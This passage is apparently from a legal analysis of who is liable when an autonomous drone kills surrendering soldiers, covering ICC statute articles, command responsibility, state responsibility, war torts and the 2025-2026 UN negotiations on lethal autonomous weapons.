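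A rule based on near certainty also gives odd results when the numbers are large. If each patrol carries a 3 per cent risk of a wrongful strike, a minister who approves 300 patrols is practically certain that one will occur, so Article 30, read literally, might cover the minister but not a captain who launches only one patrol. Courts would probably resist that reading, because it would also cover anyone who runs a long artillery campaign knowing that some shells will kill the wrong people. The prosecutor would also struggle to identify which killing the minister knew about.

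### Committing a crime and ordering one

Article 25 lists the ways a person can take part in a crime, including committing it alone, with others or "through another person". A court would presumably treat a drone like a rifle, because a drone is not a person. A commander who used a drone to murder someone would then have committed the crime directly.

The statute also covers ordering a crime, but only if somebody then commits or attempts it. If the reckless commander tells an operator to launch the drone, and the operator believes it is an ordinary patrol, neither the operator nor the drone has a guilty mind, so the commander has not ordered a crime. Engineers are even less likely to be liable, because the statute punishes people who help with a crime only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, or knowingly contribute to a group's criminal plan.

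Denying quarter, a separate war crime, means declaring or ordering that there will be no survivors. Sending out a weapon that cannot accept a surrender resembles such an order. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mentions the ban on denying quarter in stating that it is difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations, including against surrendering soldiers. But the criminal offence requires a commander to address the order to subordinate forces and to want to threaten the enemy or fight on the basis that nobody survives, so it does not cover a commander who merely neglected to check how the drone recognises surrender.

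### Command responsibility without a guilty subordinate

Article 28 makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they:

1. knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit those crimes, and
2. failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or refer them for investigation.

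The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than the knowledge Article 30 requires, and at first sight this standard fits the careless commander well.

Article 28 is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires subordinates who commit crimes. A platoon that shoots prisoners has committed a war crime, and the court then asks what its commander did about it. The drone that bombed the column also killed people, but it committed no crime because it cannot have the intent or knowledge the law requires. The duty to refer crimes for investigation makes little sense either, since nobody can prosecute a drone.

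Commanders are hard to convict even for crimes by human subordinates. The ICC convicted Bemba under Article 28 in 2016 for murders, rapes and pillage by troops he had sent into the Central African Republic, and sentenced him to 18 years. In 2018 a majority of the appeal judges acquitted him, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the limits on what a remote commander could do about crimes in a foreign country. A commander who has lost contact with a drone is even more remote than Bemba was.

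Some lawyers have considered extending the doctrine of command responsibility to machines. In a 2013 report to the UN, Christof Heyns wrote that holding a commander accountable for a robot subordinate might seem analogous to doing so for a human one, but that the traditional doctrine depends on a subordinate who plans or commits a crime. He also doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough to justify criminal liability.

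To extend command responsibility to autonomous weapons, the law would have to count machines as "forces" and count as "crimes" acts that would be crimes if a person did them with the usual intent. A commander's duty to punish could become a duty to ground the other drones and report the fault. The main benefit is that officers could no longer avoid liability by not asking questions.

The argument against treating a machine as a subordinate under Article 28 is about fairness. The article allows a court to convict a commander for what they should have known, but only if someone else has committed a war crime. If the subordinate is a machine, the court would be convicting the commander of a war crime for negligence alone, when no human intended any wrong. This worry is less serious if the commander's offence is the failure to supervise, which is how some judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal understood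 command responsibility. A legislature could also create a new offence of releasing a weapon without adequate checks, which would be complete at launch, like Iowa's offence of setting a spring gun. This would punish careless commanders without labelling them war criminals.

### When the guilty mind has to exist

In most legal systems, the guilty act and the guilty mind must coincide. Someone who plans to run over a rival, drops the plan and hits him by accident a week later is not guilty of murder. A commander who was asleep at tn might therefore seem unable to have had a guilty mind when the soldiers died.

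But legal liability depends on the commander's state of mind when releasing the drone. The murderous commander's act and intention coincide at tm. Similarly, a poisoner who posts chocolates to a victim commits murder even if the poisoner is asleep or remorseful when the victim eats one. The delay between tm and tn therefore does not by itself protect anyone from liability.

The requirement that the guilty act and the guilty mind coincide is harder to meet when the fault comes after the launch. Suppose a careful commander releases the drone at noon and learns at four that the unit on the coast road will surrender at five. The radio link works, but the commander does nothing. English courts have dealt with similar cases in two ways. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a motorist drove on to a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move. The court treated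 driving on to the foot and staying there as one continuing act, so it was enough that he formed the intention partway through. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering, and went to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and, once he knew of it, had a duty to deal with it. Either approach would fit the case of the commander who ignores the four o'clock report.

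A commander who switched off the radio at take-off never receives that report. Lawyers have developed doctrines of prior fault for people who disable themselves beforehand. The civil-law version is *actio libera in causa*, "an action free in its cause", and its usual example is someone who drinks to get up the nerve for a killing. In *People v. Decina* (1956), a driver had an epileptic seizure and killed four children. New York's highest court held that his choice to drive alone, knowing he was prone to seizures, could support a criminal charge even though he was not conscious of what the car was doing.

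In 1985, the American criminal lawyer Paul Robinson proposed that when people cause the conditions of their own legal defence, courts should judge them by their state of mind at the time they did so. Under this approach, a commander who cut the link to avoid hearing about surrenders would be liable for intentional killing if the aim was for surrendering soldiers to die. A commander who cut it to save battery power, aware of the danger, would be liable for recklessness.

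So prior fault lets a court look back to tm, but recklessness at tm still doesn't count as knowledge. Decina was charged with criminal negligence, and drivers like him are liable because ordinary criminal law has offences for negligent and reckless killing. Under military law, American service members can likewise be charged with involuntary manslaughter for culpable negligence and with dereliction of duty for simple neglect. The reckless and careless commanders are therefore more likely to face a court martial at home than a war-crimes trial, if their own army chooses to prosecute.

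### States that pay and states that don't

A state is responsible under international law if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. Under them, a state can be responsible even if no individual is personally guilty. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes a 2022 report in which states at the UN weapons talks confirmed that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons.

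In the surrender case, the attack is easy to attribute to the state, because an officer released the drone on duty. Proving a breach can be harder, because it may depend on whether the attacker should have recognised the surrender. If any competent pilot would have seen the raised hands, the state can hardly escape responsibility by sending a machine that couldn't. But if low sun on fresh snow would have fooled a pilot too, the state can argue that no attacker could have been expected to recognise the surrender, and that it therefore broke no rule and owes nothing.

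Even when there is a breach, the claim normally belongs to the dead soldiers' state, not their families. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay $325 million for harm in a war that had ended nearly twenty years earlier, and the money went to the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

A bombing near Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows how these rules can leave families without court-ordered compensation. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, had American aircraft bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. The bombs killed around a hundred people, many of them civilians. German prosecutors closed their investigation because Klein had believed that only insurgents were there. Germany voluntarily paid families about $5,000 each, and in 2016 its highest civil court rejected further claims, holding that the German law on official liability did not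 cover military operations abroad.

In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" for autonomous weapons. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or trespass, for which a court can award compensation. Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon may sink a cruise ship or destroy a village although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, so no one can be convicted of a crime. Crootof therefore wanted states to be accountable for serious violations of the law of war by their weapons, and compared this to the way modern tort law developed to deal with the accidents of the industrial revolution. In a 2022 article, Crootof proposed that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts of war.

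War torts would have helped the Kunduz families, who would not have needed to prove what the colonel believed. War torts would also give states a financial reason to buy drones that make fewer mistakes, though a rich state might budget for the payments. The 2022 version addresses civilian harm, so it would need widening to cover soldiers who had surrendered. States would also have to agree to pay their enemies for accidents, which few have shown any wish to do.

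| Legal route | What a prosecutor or claimant must prove | What the soldiers' families could receive |
|---|---|---|
| War crime under Article 30 | The commander knew, or was practically certain, that the drone would kill surrendering soldiers | A conviction and court-ordered reparations |
| Command responsibility | Human subordinates committed crimes that the commander knew or should have known about | The same |
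| Manslaughter or neglect of duty in national law | Recklessness or negligence, depending on the country | A conviction, often without compensation |
| State responsibility | The state broke the law of war | Compensation, usually paid to their government |
| War torts, if states adopted them | The weapon caused harm that the scheme covers | Compensation without anyone's conviction |

Reparations at the ICC depend on a conviction, so more than 5,000 victims who had taken part in the Bemba case lost their claim when the appeal judges acquitted him. Compensation from a state avoids that risk, but it doesn't give the families everything Sparrow thinks they are owed, because a government can pay without ever telling them who launched the drone or why.

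### The draft of December 2025

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose 1996 protocol regulates mines. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records the group's progress as of December 18 of that year.

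That draft accepts that people can control a weapon through decisions made in advance. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and says that to achieve this, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. They should also ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its mission without human intervention, that someone can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself, and that a human assesses the legal obligations. The draft says states "should" take these measures, but it prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires.

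The limit on engagements might have saved the column. A drone required to return after one strike would have destroyed its truck at two o'clock and been back in its hangar by five. Another clause would have restricted these weapons to "military objects". If that phrase excludes people, the clause would have kept the drone from attacking soldiers at all. But a lawyer could read the phrase as a loose way of writing "military objectives", a broader term that can include combatants.

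The draft says that people and states remain accountable for their decisions "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The same talks had adopted this principle in 2019. It rules out holding the drone responsible, but it doesn't establish that any particular person is guilty. The commander remains accountable "in accordance with applicable international law", so Article 30's knowledge requirement still applies. The draft also requires states to have internal procedures for investigating incidents, but it doesn't mention compensation for victims.

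The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the principle but argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This is true in practice, because investigators can more easily identify who is liable when somebody was clearly in control. But as a legal principle, it could excuse a commander who gave up control.

### What changed by September 2026

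At the group's March session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations objected that this was too weak. The American phrase describes how carefully a person acts, so a commander could satisfy it at tm without having any power over what happens afterwards.

By July the draft had gained a requirement that these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but had lost the restriction to military objects. The ICRC asked for a stricter version of that restriction, covering only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike, which a tank can't do. The ICRC also repeated its call to ban autonomous weapons that target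 people, including any that a person's presence can trigger.

On September 3, the day before the session was due to end, the chair circulated a new version without the paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties states already had. Switzerland called the new text a minimum and warned against weakening it further.

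IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced out several safeguards on the last day of the UN negotiations, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that this happened in a closed meeting with the cameras off. Each of the two countries had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Several of the deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's 2023 directive, which the United States was revising at the time.

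The group continued past its deadline and adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of September 5. Human Rights Watch listed the main deletions, and delegations named others at a meeting the following week. France's list is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of that meeting.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | What happened to it |
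|---|---|---|
| Ethics | States should ensure due regard for ethical considerations | Deleted |
| Scope | Compliance with international law, in particular the law of war | Narrowed to the law of war |
| Design and development | The rules apply to design, development and use | References to design and development deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required by the July draft | Deleted |
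| Manufacture and transfer of unlawful weapons | States shall refrain | Removed by the chair on September 3 |
| Changes to a weapon's mission by the weapon itself | None that are significant without human intervention | Absent, according to France |
| Human review of targets before a strike | Included during the negotiations | Deleted, according to the Washington Post |

The deletion of human review matters most here, because review would probably have saved the column. Removing predictability from the text makes it harder to argue that a commander must know how a drone will behave before releasing it, although the general law on precautions still supports that argument. Panama also regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. In the December draft, that guidance included the limits on duration, area and number of engagements, so it is unsafe to assume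 that states agreed to those limits in their original form.

The adopted report still describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that human judgement and control are necessary to comply with the law, and restricts weapons that can't comply. It also covers responsibility and accountability, though France wanted more work on how accountability would operate in practice.

Before the adoption, the chair recorded the group's understanding of its description of these weapons. Like the Pentagon's directive, the description excludes weapons that attack only a specific group of targets people have picked out, but it covers the commander's drone, which itself determines what counts as a legitimate target. In the same United Nations transcript, Turkey recorded its understanding that control need not be constant or direct, and that one paragraph allowed autonomous functions within limits a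 human had authorised earlier. This interpretation is close to Devitt's position, but it was one state's, and Turkey insisted that the text created no new legal obligations.

### The Review Conference in November

The report left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from November 16. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed fifteen days of treaty negotiations in each of the next two years (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A group of seven countries wanted a draft treaty by the end of 2027. On October 29, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

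On November 21, the conference gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but it did not agree to negotiate a treaty. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate".

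According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. In September it had praised the group's progress and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies and when modified weapons need a new legal review. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the United States had formally approached at least six countries for support on the draft text.

Russia held that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and argued that these weapons could reduce harm. At the September meeting it had said that human control is important but that each state should decide what form that control takes. Under that approach, an order given three days before a strike could count as control in one army and not in another.

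The states seeking a treaty argued that the existing law of war was not designed for automated decisions about targets. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", given that any state could block consensus.

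The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Its two main proposals, a ban on weapons that target people and a rule restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, would have protected the soldiers in the column without anyone having to prove what the commander knew. Supporters can raise them again in 2027, but adopting either will require the agreement of the United States and Russia.
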